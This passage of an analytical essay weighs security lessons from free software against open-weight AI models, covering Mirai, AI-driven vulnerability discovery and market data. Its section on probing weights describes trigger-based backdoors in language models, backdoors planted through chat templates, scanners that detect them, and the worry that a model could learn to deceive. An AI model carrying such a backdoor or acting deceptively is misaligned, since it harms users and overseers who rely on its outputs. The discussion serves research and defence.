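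Dave Aitel (2010), in *Open Source Not Exploited More Often*, objected that one widely attacked bug in the blogging software WordPress could change the overall result. He also pointed out that Microsoft releases its patches in batches. If ten fixes come out on the same day, an attacker needs to exploit only one of the flaws, and the other nine may never appear in the data. Open source projects release fixes one at a time, so each release gives attackers a new opportunity. Batching could therefore produce much of the difference even if the visibility of the code had no effect. The alerts also don't include attacks on flaws that nobody had yet discovered, or the flaws that reviewers removed before release. Ransbotham accepts that early review may make open software safer overall.

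*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* separates the effect of publishing a flaw from the effect of publishing code. It compares flaws whose details became public at once with flaws disclosed in a more limited way. Full disclosure led to earlier attacks on more targets, but it didn't seem to increase the total volume of attacks.

Guido Schryen (2011), in *Is Open Source Security a Myth?*, looked at defenders instead. He compared 17 widely used packages, choosing open and closed products that do similar jobs, such as Firefox and Internet Explorer. For each flaw in these packages listed in the US national database up to January 2009, he checked whether the maker had released a patch by the end of the following month. In the median open package, 17.6% of the flaws had no patch, compared with 30.4% in the median closed one.

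Six of the nine closed packages came from Microsoft, and the share of flaws left unpatched varied enormously among them, so the comparison isn't a clear win for openness. Microsoft had left 4% of the flaws in Office 2003 unpatched, and 66% of those in Internet Explorer 7. Among the other closed packages, Apple had left 7% unpatched in Mac OS X and Oracle 13% in its database. Schryen concludes that the maker's policy matters more than whether the code is open. The flaws in closed packages were somewhat more severe, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. With only 17 packages, he could easily have missed a moderate difference.

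*Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (2010) is consistent with this. It examined up to a decade of data on popular open and closed programs and found that circumstances outside the software influenced how quickly people discovered flaws much more than the software's own properties did. None of these studies is recent or close to an experiment. Together they suggest that opening the code makes little difference to how many flaws go unrepaired, but that attacks may start a few days earlier once a flaw is known. Those few days matter much more to someone who updates once a quarter than to someone who updates overnight.

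### Strong encryption

Governments have sometimes tried to stop people publishing code even when it works as intended. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, together with its source code. Copies soon spread abroad, although US export law treated strong encryption as a munition. The US government investigated Zimmermann for three years and dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. By then MIT Press had published the source code as a book, which people in other countries could buy and scan.

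Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish his own encryption method, and the State Department told him he needed an export licence. He sued in 1995. In *Bernstein v. United States*, an appeals panel ruled in 1999 that the export rules were an unconstitutional restraint on speech, but the court withdrew the ruling so that more judges could rehear the case. In January 2000, before any rehearing, the government changed its rules to let people post open encryption code online if they notified it. The case left no binding appeal ruling, though people often cite it as having established that code is speech. A different appeals court did decide later in 2000 that the US constitution protects source code.

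Police and intelligence agencies feared that encryption would make it impossible to listen in on criminals and spies. The US courts' annual wiretap reports come closest to measuring this. They began counting encrypted wiretaps around 2000, and the report for 2012 was the first to include any in which encryption had stopped the police from reading messages. In 2019, this happened in more than 400 of the roughly 3,200 wiretaps that judges authorised. The fear partly came true, but much later than predicted, and mainly after phones and messaging apps had started to encrypt everything by default.

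These figures leave out cases in which the police expected encryption and never asked for a wiretap. Other official numbers have been less accurate. The FBI used to say it had been unable to open nearly 7,800 phones in a year, but in 2018 it admitted counting many of them more than once. The correct number was probably between 1,000 and 2,000.

The restrictions also did some harm. To comply with them, American companies had built deliberately weak encryption into products for export. In 2015 researchers showed that many websites and browsers still supported it, and that attackers could trick them into using it. Online banking and shopping depend on strong encryption, though its total benefits are harder to measure. Nobody can say how much longer the export rules would have kept strong encryption from criminals had they stayed in place, since programmers outside the United States could write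 it too.

### SATAN, Metasploit and Mirai

In April 1995 Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released SATAN, a free program that scanned the computers on a network for well-known weaknesses. Farmer lost his job at Silicon Graphics over it, and newspapers compared the release to handing out weapons. The predicted surge in break-ins did not happen. The CERT Coordination Center recorded 2,340 reported security incidents in 1994 and 2,412 in 1995, a rise of 3% while the internet roughly doubled in size. Reporting was voluntary and many victims never noticed a break-in, so the count could have missed a modest increase. SATAN doesn't seem to have helped defenders much either, since nearly two thirds of the prominent websites Farmer surveyed in late 1996 had serious weaknesses.

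SATAN only looked for weaknesses, whereas Metasploit, which H. D. Moore released in 2003, can break in. It is a collection of exploits (programs that take advantage of a particular flaw) with tools for running them. Critics expected it to let unskilled people carry out skilled attacks, and criminals do use it. Companies also use it to test their own defences or to convince reluctant managers that a flaw is real.

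The security company Recorded Future identified more than 10,000 servers controlling malware in 2020. About a quarter of them used Metasploit or Cobalt Strike. Cobalt Strike was the more common of the two, although it is a closed commercial product that its maker sells only to approved customers, and criminals used pirated copies. Some of the servers probably belonged to legitimate testers, and a count of servers can't show how many attacks would have happened anyway with other tools.

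Publishing the source code of the Mirai malware helped attackers. Mirai infected security cameras, video recorders and home routers by trying about 60 factory-set combinations of username and password, then used the devices to flood websites with traffic. On 30 September 2016, ten days after a record-breaking attack on the journalist Brian Krebs's website, one of Mirai's creators posted the code on a hacker forum. Others almost immediately used it to build their own networks of infected devices. Three weeks after the release, someone other than its creators used a version of Mirai in an attack that hit Dyn, a company that directs internet traffic, and made Twitter, Netflix and many other sites hard to reach for hours. In November, another version disrupted the connections of about 900,000 Deutsche Telekom customers.

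Researchers have measured the harm from Mirai unusually well, because infected devices searched the whole internet for new victims and so could be counted. A team led by Manos Antonakakis found that the number of infected devices rose from between 200,000 and 300,000 to a peak of about 600,000 in late November, after somebody added a new way of breaking into routers, then fell to about 100,000 by February. The team identified 33 independent groups of control servers. Mirai was already dangerous before the release, so only part of this counts as marginal risk, but the copycats could hardly have appeared so quickly without the published code.

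Anderson's argument depends on defenders being able to fix the weaknesses they find, and most of Mirai's victims couldn't. Many of the devices had passwords that their owners couldn't change and manufacturers that never sent out updates. Security firms used the published code to recognise infections, but the weakness it exploited was already known. Publishing the code therefore gave attackers a finished tool without helping most victims protect their devices.

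### AI finds flaws faster than people fix them

By late 2026, finding flaws is no longer limited by how many people are willing to read code. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, April 2026) describes giving Anthropic's model a program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet, and asking it to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed what might be wrong and ran the program to check. A second copy of the model then judged whether the finding was real and important.

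One of the findings was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD that let an attacker crash machines remotely. The thousand runs that produced this and several dozen other findings cost less than $20,000. Another finding was a 16-year-old flaw in the video library FFmpeg that years of automated testing had missed. The model identified thousands of serious vulnerabilities in open and closed software. Security professionals checked 198 of its reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them.

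Mythos Preview was also good at attacking software. It turned known flaws in Firefox into working exploits 181 times, while Anthropic's previous model had done so twice in several hundred attempts. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more in the long run, as they did from earlier automated testing tools, but think attackers might benefit first. When they published, developers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities the model had found.

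The backlog is partly due to a shortage of people who can check reports. OpenSSL, the library that had Heartbleed, used to get about nine security reports and enquiries a month and now gets as many as 70, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People*. Of just over 400 vulnerability reports in a year, 43 led to a published flaw. Showing that a supposed flaw is harmless can take longer than confirming a real one. The maintainers of curl, a data transfer tool built into a huge number of devices, stopped accepting security reports for all of July so they could rest. According to TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem*, Google stopped taking submissions to its reward programme for open source flaws on 1 October after a surge of invalid ones, many written by AI.

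Filtering AI bug reports helps maintainers a great deal. Microsoft and GitHub ran an AI system on six open source projects and found 9,791 possible problems, according to Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence ohrožuje lidi, na kterých stojí Linux i další klíčový software*. After removing duplicates and having specialists check the rest, they sent the maintainers 99 reports, each with a suggested fix. By 15 November the maintainers had fixed 55 of the problems. Wolf and Cochran (2026) titled GitHub's account of the trial *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, which is fair, but AI fixes need checking too. In the podcast *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*, Bressers (2026) interviews a co-author of the study behind that finding.

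Closed software has also seen a surge in newly found flaws. Microsoft's monthly security release fixed 63 flaws in November 2025 and 1,235 in November 2026, according to Observer's *Why Major Technology Systems Keep Experiencing Outages, and What Leaders Should Do* (2026). FOSS Force's *Fresh Eyes on Old Code* (2026) points out that such numbers don't show that software is getting worse, because most of the flaws had been there for years.

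Microsoft's AI can read Windows' source code and most attackers can't, which weakens Anderson's case for equivalence. In the earlier example, outsiders without the code did most of the testing. Suppose Microsoft now adds AI searches of the source code equivalent to 10 million hours of testing. If λ is still 100, the attacker's search takes about 50 times as long as it would for an open program that had received the same testing, up from 1.5 times. AI may therefore favour closed software, provided its makers search it thoroughly and attackers can't read the code.

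For open software, the answer depends a lot on whether attackers and defenders find the same bugs. Carlini and colleagues told each copy of their model to concentrate on a different file, partly so that the copies wouldn't find the same bug hundreds of times. That suggests that two people with similar models will often find the same bugs, unlike the attacker and defender in Anderson's million-bug example. A defender who searches first can then fix many of the bugs an attacker would have found.

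### The rush to patch

Speed also matters more after someone has found a flaw. Maintainers usually keep the flaw secret under an embargo until a fix is ready. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) describes an article in which Anil Madhavapeddy argues that AI agents can turn small public clues into working attacks, so embargoes protect users less than they used to. This is a problem for projects that work in the open, because the fix itself may be visible before most users can install it. Closed products have the same problem in a milder form, since attackers also use AI to work backwards from finished patches.

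Users have not sped up to match. Kumari's *AI makes finding open source flaws easier* cites a study in which organisations took 358 days to fix half of the known flaws in the outside components they used. With delays that long, the few days' head start in Ransbotham's data would be a minor part of the problem.

Installing every patch at once can itself cause outages. In November 2026, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, the US aviation authority and several other organisations had serious outages within about a week. The government and the companies said there was no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the cases, according to the Associated Press story *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026), in the Los Angeles Times. But AI had recently helped to uncover serious flaws in PHP, an open source language used by many websites. The director of national intelligence,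 Jay Clayton, said that patching those flaws had caused an outage at the National Security Agency.

The agency itself mentioned only routine maintenance, and Microsoft blamed a hidden defect in a network fix that it had been rolling out since the summer. So the evidence that hurried patching caused any of these outages is mostly one official's statement about one of them. It is still plausible that hurried patching causes outages, because an administrator with a thousand fixes to install can't test each one carefully.

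### Rebuilding source code from finished programs

Secrecy protects closed software only as long as the executable is hard to read, and AI is making executables easier to read. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* describes how Maurice Heumann used a group of AI agents to rebuild the source code of the 2009 game *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2* in three months. The rebuilt code now contains 99% of the game's functions, and 83% of them match the original byte for byte. The computing would have cost $200,000 to $250,000 at list prices, but it cost about €1,200 on flat-rate subscriptions.

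The first month's work was useless because the agents wrote readable code that did the wrong things, and the agent reviewing it let it through. Heumann solved this with an automatic check that translated each rebuilt function back into machine code and compared it with the game. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids*, from October 2026, says the work suits AI so well because of this kind of check, which lets agents keep trying until the result matches. Better tools have also helped. Tom's Hardware's *Why native PC ports of console games are suddenly everywhere* describes a new toolkit that gives an agent access to dozens of analysis programs at once, which people used to operate separately.

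An attacker may need only a rough reading of the part that handles passwords, rather than a perfect copy. Carlini and colleagues also used Mythos Preview to find flaws in closed programs. In the model, AI reduces λ for any program that customers can get hold of. If λ fell from 100 to 2 in the last example, the closed program's advantage would shrink from about 50-fold back to 1.5-fold. Customers could use the same methods to check closed products for flaws, although many licences forbid it. These methods don't work on software that runs only on its owner's servers, because outsiders never receive a copy to take apart.

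### Two factoring records in 16 days

Open code can also help attackers who aren't looking for flaws in it, because their AI agents can build on it. RSA, a widely used encryption method, is safe only while nobody can find the two prime factors of a very large number. The public record for doing so had stood at 829 bits (binary digits) since 2020. PostQuantum.com's September 2026 article *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* reports that the record was broken twice that month. Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition reached 862 bits on 3 September with its Devin agent, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 bits on 19 September with Claude. The agents adapted existing open source software to run on graphics chips, using otherwise idle machines.

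Weis said that many organisations with data centres full of such chips could now break 1,024-bit keys. For more than a decade, standards bodies had advised people to abandon keys of that length, so the danger is mainly to old equipment. An intelligence agency could have written its own factoring software and kept its success secret. The public software makes the attack possible for people who couldn't have written it, but owners of old equipment can also learn from the public records that they need to replace their keys.

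### A company that closed its code

Cal.com, which makes meeting-scheduling software, is the best-documented case of a company closing its code in 2026 because of AI. It did so in mid-April, a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why*, Bailey Pumfleet argued that finding flaws used to take a skilled person a long time, but anyone can now use an AI model to search public code for them. The company still publishes a hobbyist version, Cal.diy, under a permissive licence. An unsympathetic FOSS Force report said Pumfleet followed this with a post declaring "Open source is dead".

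A reader quoted in Slashdot's *Cal.com Is Going Closed Source Because of AI* (2026) made the obvious reply that the company could use the same AI to fix its software. A month later, Avery Pennarun of the networking company Tailscale discussed the decision on stage with Cal.com's chief executive. In his introduction to the transcript (apenwarr, *Web Summit Vancouver 2026*, 2026), he suggests that reviewing code may soon be the bottleneck, and that AI can do the reviewing too. The experience of OpenSSL and curl suggests that this is too optimistic for volunteer projects at present, but a company with paid engineers and one product to look after is better placed to try it.

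Pumfleet's argument is stronger for Cal.com than it would be for most software. Cal.com's main product runs on the company's own servers, so attackers have no finished program to take apart, and the company can still use AI to check the code. It had also rewritten important parts, including the way users log in, so the old public versions are a less reliable guide to the current one. Cal.com has not shown that closing its code has reduced attacks. The same approach wouldn't work for a library like OpenSSL, because it has to run on other people's machines and anyone may keep copying the versions already released. People who run Cal.diy on their own servers are worse off than before, since their code is still public and appears to lack the rewritten login system.

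## How far does the experience of free software apply to model weights?

Cal.com could close the next version of its code but could not take back the last one, and a company that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back either. Similarities like this lead many people to treat free software as a guide to open weights. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 blog post from Astral Codex Ten, introduces open-weight AI as "like open-source software". The comparison is accurate for some properties and badly wrong for others.

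In 2024, the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, found it useful to compare open AI with open software. Its *With Open Source Artificial Intelligence, Don’t Forget the Lessons* recalled a similar debate about open software in the 1990s. It described a general consensus among security specialists that publishing tools both attackers and defenders can use helps defenders more than it harms them. Later that year, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024) were more doubtful in *Open-Access AI*. They expected some of the benefits of open source to carry over, but argued that weights without training data don't let outsiders do what made open source work. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *If open source is to win, it must go public*, argued that open AI will not become a public good, as comparable software did, unless public institutions provide some of what people need to use it.

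### Reading source code and probing weights

Anyone who can program can read free software, even if few do. Reading the code has never been a complete safeguard, though, as Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained in his lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). He started from the fact that the C compiler is itself written in C, so programmers use the old compiler to build the new one.

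An attacker first changes the compiler so that it adds a secret password whenever it translates the Unix login program. Anyone reading the compiler's source code would notice this, so the attacker adds a second change that makes the compiler insert both changes whenever it translates a compiler. The attacker builds an executable from this version, installs it, and deletes both changes from the source. The source code of the compiler and the login program is now clean, but every compiler built with the installed one carries the attack, and every login program built with any of these compilers accepts the secret password. Thompson concluded that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." wiert.me's *Ken Thompson* (2016) gives two real cases of malware working through programming tools, Delphi in 2009 and Apple's Xcode in 2015.

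Programmers can check for this attack. They build the compiler's source with a second, unrelated compiler, use the result to build the same source again, and compare the outcome with the suspect executable. If the two files are identical, the executable matches its source, unless both compilers carry the same attack. Debian and other projects apply a broader version of the idea, called reproducible builds, in which independent people build the same program and should get identical files.

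Weights are like the executable in Thompson's story. The nearest thing to source code is the training data and training code, which most open-weight developers don't publish, so outsiders have nothing to rebuild the weights from. Hatta points out in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) that even when a developer publishes everything, a second training run won't normally produce identical weights, because the result depends on details such as the type of chip and the order in which it adds numbers. Researchers have trained several smaller models reproducibly, so the obstacles are engineering and cost. Hatta accepts that nobody could reasonably demand exact reproduction of a model with a trillion weights at 2026 prices, and suggests that outsiders rerun only samples of the training. The checkpoints published with K2 Horizon could in principle allow this. But an exact match would only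 prove that the weights came from the stated data, and somebody would still have to search that data for anything harmful.

A model can have a backdoor too, behaving normally until its input contains a trigger. *Beyond Trusting Trust* (2025) argues that this would be harder to find than Thompson's attack, which follows fixed logic that a specialist can trace in the compiler's machine code. A coding model might write exploitable code only when the input includes a certain copyright notice, and anyone who found the flaw might think it was an ordinary mistake.

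Researchers have no way to read the weights, so they probe them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a Microsoft scanner detected 36 of 41 models with planted fixed responses and flagged none of 13 clean ones. The largest model tested had 14 billion weights, while Kimi K3.1 Pro has 200 times as many, and the scanner may miss triggers that depend on context. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied small models that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Its tools distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but the internal features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the switch.

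Theoretical results give defenders some hope. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who installs a secret rule purely by labelling training examples according to it. Since the training process learned the rule from those examples, a defender with the weights and equally many labelled examples can learn it the same way, so no rule can be easy to install by this route and impossible to recover. The defender still has to find inputs that set off the backdoor, which may be the hard part, and the proof doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights directly. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, prove that for a large class of networks, a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that is undetectable even to someone with all the weights. Their backdoor lets the trainer find very different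 inputs that the network treats as nearly the same, which is quite different from making a chatbot write bad code on command.

Thompson's attack is also deliberate, whereas Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warns that training might give a model a tendency to deceive that nobody intended, which ordinary software never develops.

Some of what comes with a model is readable. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) explains that the download often includes a template, a short piece of code that arranges the user's messages before the model processes them. By changing only the template, the researchers planted working backdoors in eighteen models. CISA's advice fits this case well, since it asked sites that distribute models to adopt the security principles for package registries, and toolmakers to make it possible to trace what a release contains. CISA also distinguished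 harm that the person running a model wants to cause from harm they want to prevent, and its software lessons are mostly about the second kind. It conceded that users who have a model's weights but not its training data can do little to verify the weights.

### Sending back a repair

A programmer who finds a fault in free software can send the maintainers a proposed change. If they merge it, every user can install the result. Intel and AMD keep Linux working on their chips this way. Nobel and colleagues argue that nobody can do the same for an open-weight model, because an outsider without the training data can't predict what a change to the weights will do. For example, people noticed that some chatbots overused the word "delve", but could only guess which training texts had caused it.

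Outsiders appear to contribute far less to models published by organisations than to company-owned software projects. Ye and Zhou (2026), in *From OSS to Open Source AI*, compared about 1.4 million software projects on GitHub with about 1.4 million models on Hugging Face. Among people who had made changes to models published by organisations, 80% belonged to the organisation, 19% worked for Hugging Face and about 1% came from outside. An earlier study of company-owned software projects found that outsiders had made 57% of the changes. The first study's figures count people and the earlier study's figure counts changes, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

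The median software project had 24 changes and the median model 2. The averages were much further apart, at 1,464 and about 11, because a few enormous software projects pull up the software average. Even the medians may exaggerate the difference, since one change to a model's page can represent months of training. The topics of discussion may be more revealing. On GitHub, 43% of discussions were bug reports, while on Hugging Face the most common topic, at 40%, was how to use the model. Outsiders do improve models by fine-tuning them, but they usually publish the result as a separate model, leaving the original unchanged.

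Fine-tuning can correct some faults. Faults that come from the training data or the design of the network may need retraining, and users then have to wait for the developer, much as they would with a closed product. Even when a better version appears, the old one stays in use. Llama 3.1 8B, released in July 2024, had about 6 million downloads a month in May 2025, according to the original version of Tan and colleagues' paper, and the 2026 revision gives the same figure for January 2026. Old software also stays in use, as the downloads of vulnerable Log4j showed. But a repaired Log4j does the same job as the faulty one, whereas a new model gives different answers, so a firm has good reason to delay switching because it has to retest whatever it has built on the old model.

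### The cost of improving the core

Someone with a laptop can improve Linux, but advancing a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. One of the ten developers Ye and Zhou interviewed said his or her company had invested over $500 million in a year, 70% of it in computing. Open source gained a lot from people who tried ideas at their own expense, and very few people can pay for experiments on this scale.

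Nobel and colleagues argued that a brilliant engineer outside Meta could not have used Llama 2 to build Llama 3, because Meta had kept the training data secret. They concluded that open-weight models can't have true forks. This slightly overstates the limits, since a firm with enough chips can continue training from published weights in its own direction, although it can't rerun the original training with different choices.

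They also feared that Meta would control how open models developed. Meta has since turned to closed models. Llama's users kept their old weights but had no practical way to produce the next Llama themselves, so anyone who wanted a better model had to find another developer. By contrast, when HashiCorp changed Terraform's licence, users continued developing it from the last open version. The release of K2 Horizon with its data and code answers the objection about missing data for that model, but the cost of computing remains an obstacle.

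Copyleft is also less effective for model weights. It made companies publish their GCC front ends as source code that other programmers could read and merge. A similar licence for weights could make a firm publish its fine-tuned version, but merging two sets of weights takes trial and error, and nobody can review the result line by line. Copyleft may be weakening even for software. Hatta reports that the maintainer of chardet, a library that detects text encoding, used an AI agent to rewrite it in about five working days and released the new version under a permissive licence. The original author objected, and it remains unsettled whether the rewrite was lawful.

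### Which parts can people replace?

In the option theory of modularity, splitting a system into modules is valuable because people can change one part and keep the rest. A neural network is close to being a single module, because training adjusts all the weights together and so makes each layer depend on how the others turned out. Another of Ye and Zhou's interviewees said that separate groups can't each take a few layers and work on them independently.

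Adapters are a partial exception. An adapter is a small set of extra weights trained for one task without changing the original weights. Users can swap adapters easily, but an adapter normally works only with the model it was trained on, so changing the model means training a new adapter.

The software around a model is much more modular. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134 posts and their comments on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own machines. It found that users assemble working systems from a model and shared programs, datasets and tests. Volunteers spend part of their time making new models work with these programs, and the study recommends that developers ensure compatibility from the first day. Most of the programs are ordinary open source software, so what is true of open source applies to them, including the risk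 from shared dependencies.

Hatta compares the Model Context Protocol to the way a program loads a library while it runs. He thinks licences can do little to control such connections, and that what matters is an open standard that no company can change alone. This agrees with O'Reilly's view that being able to swap components keeps a market open.

### The cost of running a copy

Another thousand people can use a charting library at almost no cost. That makes it nearly a pure public good, meaning that one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can keep them out. A file of weights is the same until somebody wants to run it, which for a large model takes expensive chips and a lot of electricity. Tan and colleagues therefore call frontier models impure public goods. They compare them to a free library with so many books that readers need to hire a guide to find one. (Amodei, whom The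 Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* quotes, calls models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", but he seems to mean only that they benefit the public.)

Another disadvantage of open models is that their developers get little information from users, who are spread across many hosts and private machines. A closed developer can learn from what its users ask and where the model fails.

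Tan and colleagues want public money to pay for running and adapting models as well as training them. One of their examples is the Public AI Inference Utility, a non-profit that pools donated computing and offers free access to models such as Switzerland's Apertus. They make a good case that publishing weights doesn't guarantee access. Their case that public institutions must provide it is weaker, because commercial hosts already compete to run open models, and if one closes, another can load the same weights. Tan and colleagues reply that hosting may not last and that companies can stop publishing new models.

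Publicly funded training has had mixed results. OpenEuroLLM, a group of 20 European institutions, has over 10 million hours of chip time, enough to run 1,000 chips for more than a year. The 2026 revision of the paper says that OpenEuroLLM's models are still unremarkable beside Qwen or Kimi. LAION, a non-profit that trained on public supercomputers, has done better with smaller models, and its audio model CLAP had 14 million downloads a month. The original paper said that private companies had trained all the strongest and most-used open models, but the revision changes "all" to "most".

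### Withdrawing a release

Developers can't recall code or weights once other people have copies. A free software licence is also irrevocable, while Llama's licence allows Meta to revoke it, but revoking it has little effect on copies that Meta can't find. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports Amodei's argument that developers who release weights can no longer revoke access or update safeguards. Supporters of open weights consider this lack of control a strength, as supporters of free software always have.

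Permanence matters more if what is released is more dangerous, and whether CISA's lesson about security tools applies to model weights has become contentious. In July 2026, after the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 came close to the best American models, dozens of companies, including Nvidia, Google and OpenAI, published a letter asking the US government to leave open weights unrestricted. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) calls Anthropic the most prominent holdout. In a statement on behalf of the company, Amodei disputed the letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His main worry is biology, where someone might make a virus quickly while a defence takes years. Experience with software can't settle the disagreement, because how much publication helped defenders depended on whether they could fix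 the weakness, and most of Mirai's victims couldn't.

### Which lessons carry over

| Lesson from free software | Does it apply to weights? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can recall a public release | Yes | Copies survive whatever the licence says |
| Sites that distribute shared components need good security | Yes | Model downloads can include code that an attacker can alter |
| Outsiders can build on a technology without asking | Mostly | They can fine-tune a model and build software around it, but large models cost a lot to run and some licences set conditions |
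| Outsiders can check what they are running | In part | They can probe weights, but can't read them or, usually, rebuild them |
| Modules let many people experiment cheaply | In part | Adapters, tools and surrounding software are modular; the network isn't |
| A fork protects users if the owner changes course | In part | Users can keep and further train old weights, but can't repeat the original training |
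| Publishing security tools helps defenders on balance | In part | It depends on whether defenders can fix the weakness in time |
| An outsider's repair can reach every user | No | Nobody can review and merge a change to weights as they would a change to code |
| Anyone with a laptop can improve the core | No | Frontier training takes thousands of chips |
| Copyleft brings improvements back to the shared project | No | Others could get the modified weights but couldn't reliably merge them |
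| Finished work costs almost nothing to use | No, for large models | Every request takes computing power |

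## Do open weights speed up frontier AI?

Anyone can copy a published model, but few can afford to train a better one, so we should expect open weights to spread AI more than they advance the frontier. The evidence so far fits this, though it is much stronger on how AI spreads than on what makes the best models improve.

### Open and closed models in 2025

Nobody has a full count of how much people use open and closed models, because closed developers keep their figures private and anyone can run an open model on their own machines without reporting it. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers can reach hundreds of open and closed models through one account. For each day from May to September 2025, they recorded how many tokens (pieces of text, often a word or part of one) each model processed and what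 each host charged. They matched this data to the models' scores on public benchmarks, such as GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions.

Closed models accounted for about 80% of tokens and about 96% of spending. Yet the open models that people used averaged 89.6% of the closed models' score on GPQA, and Nagle and Yue found they were 84% cheaper. Eastwood, in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, puts the saving at 87%, based on average prices per million tokens of $1.86 for closed models and $0.23 for open ones. Open models are cheap mainly because any company with the chips can host them. On OpenRouter, sixteen hosts competed to run DeepSeek-V3, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft sold GPT-5.

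Nagle and Yue then estimated what would happen if everyone using a closed model switched to an open one wherever it was both cheaper and scored better. Average prices would fall by more than 70%. In a market of about $35 billion, that would save $24.8 billion for 2025. Under other assumptions about the market's size and how models were matched, the savings ranged from $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion.

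The calculation compares models only on price and benchmark scores, so it doesn't show that users were wasting money. Nagle and Yue interpret the result as a measure of how much other things matter, such as trust or the difficulty of switching. Suppose a firm spends $10,000 a month on a closed model and could save $7,000 of that by switching. If an engineer needs two months, at $15,000 a month, to adapt and retest the firm's software, the savings take over four months to cover the cost, and by then the firm may want to change models again.

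The benchmarks may also overstate how good open models are. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found open models 4–6 months behind on those with public questions, but 8–10 months behind on those with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident. Some of the closed models that looked worse than an open alternative may therefore have been better at the work people wanted done.

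OpenRouter handles just under 1% of the market that Nagle and Yue studied. Its users chose a service built for switching between models, so Nagle and Yue expect other buyers to use open models even less. That is plausible for hosted models, but the data can't include firms that run open models on their own machines.

### The shift in 2026

A year later, the shares on OpenRouter had reversed. *The Current State of AI Tokenomics*, by OpenRouter's head of insights, Walker, reports that by late September 2026 open-weight models processed about 60% of weekly tokens but accounted for only 26% of spending. These shares imply that a token from an open-weight model cost on average about 23% as much as one from a closed model.

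The use of closed models on OpenRouter grew even as their share fell. According to JDN's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques*, OpenRouter processed about 21 trillion tokens a month in September 2025, or roughly 5 trillion a week. If closed models had 80% of that, they processed about 4 trillion a week. A year later, they had 40% of 164 trillion a week, or about 66 trillion. Their use would have grown about 16-fold, while the use of open models would have grown about 100-fold.

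Open-weight models gained share even faster on a second marketplace, run by the web hosting company Vercel. TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* reports that they rose from 13% of tokens there in April to 56% in August. They received 14% of the spending, while Anthropic alone received 64%.

Token counts exaggerate the shift in which models people rely on. Walker says that much of the work that moved to open models is routine, such as sorting documents or handling the small steps of an AI agent's task, and that agents overtook people as the main source of tokens in February. An agent may use millions of tokens on routine work and then send one difficult question to an expensive closed model. Earlier, about 52% of open models' use on OpenRouter was role-play and storytelling, according to HackerNoon's *Beyond the Hype*, a summary of OpenRouter's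 own study of 100 trillion tokens.

Both marketplaces also leave out most large customers. JDN warns that many companies buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or a cloud provider, and that OpenRouter is far from representing the whole market. In the week to 22 November, Chinese models processed 111 trillion of OpenRouter's 210 trillion tokens, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Such widely reported figures are not a good substitute for figures on open models, because some Chinese models are closed and about a third of the open-weight tokens in Walker's data ran on models from outside China.

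Some of this use would have happened without open weights, because users respond to low prices from closed developers too. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that when two of OpenAI's cheaper closed models, Terra and Luna, were discounted, their share of tokens rose from 0.7% to 7.8%. About three quarters of that gain came from other developers' models. But a closed developer can end a discount at any time, while the hosts of an open model have to keep competing with one another. The marketplace data are good evidence that open weights have made capable AI cheaper and more widely used, at least among programmers who shop around.

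### How far behind are open models?

Recent estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in capability range from about two months to ten, and much of the spread comes from the method. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index that puts models from different years on one scale. It measures the lag from the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high as the open model to the day the open model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score. By 3 December Kimi was still the best open model, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

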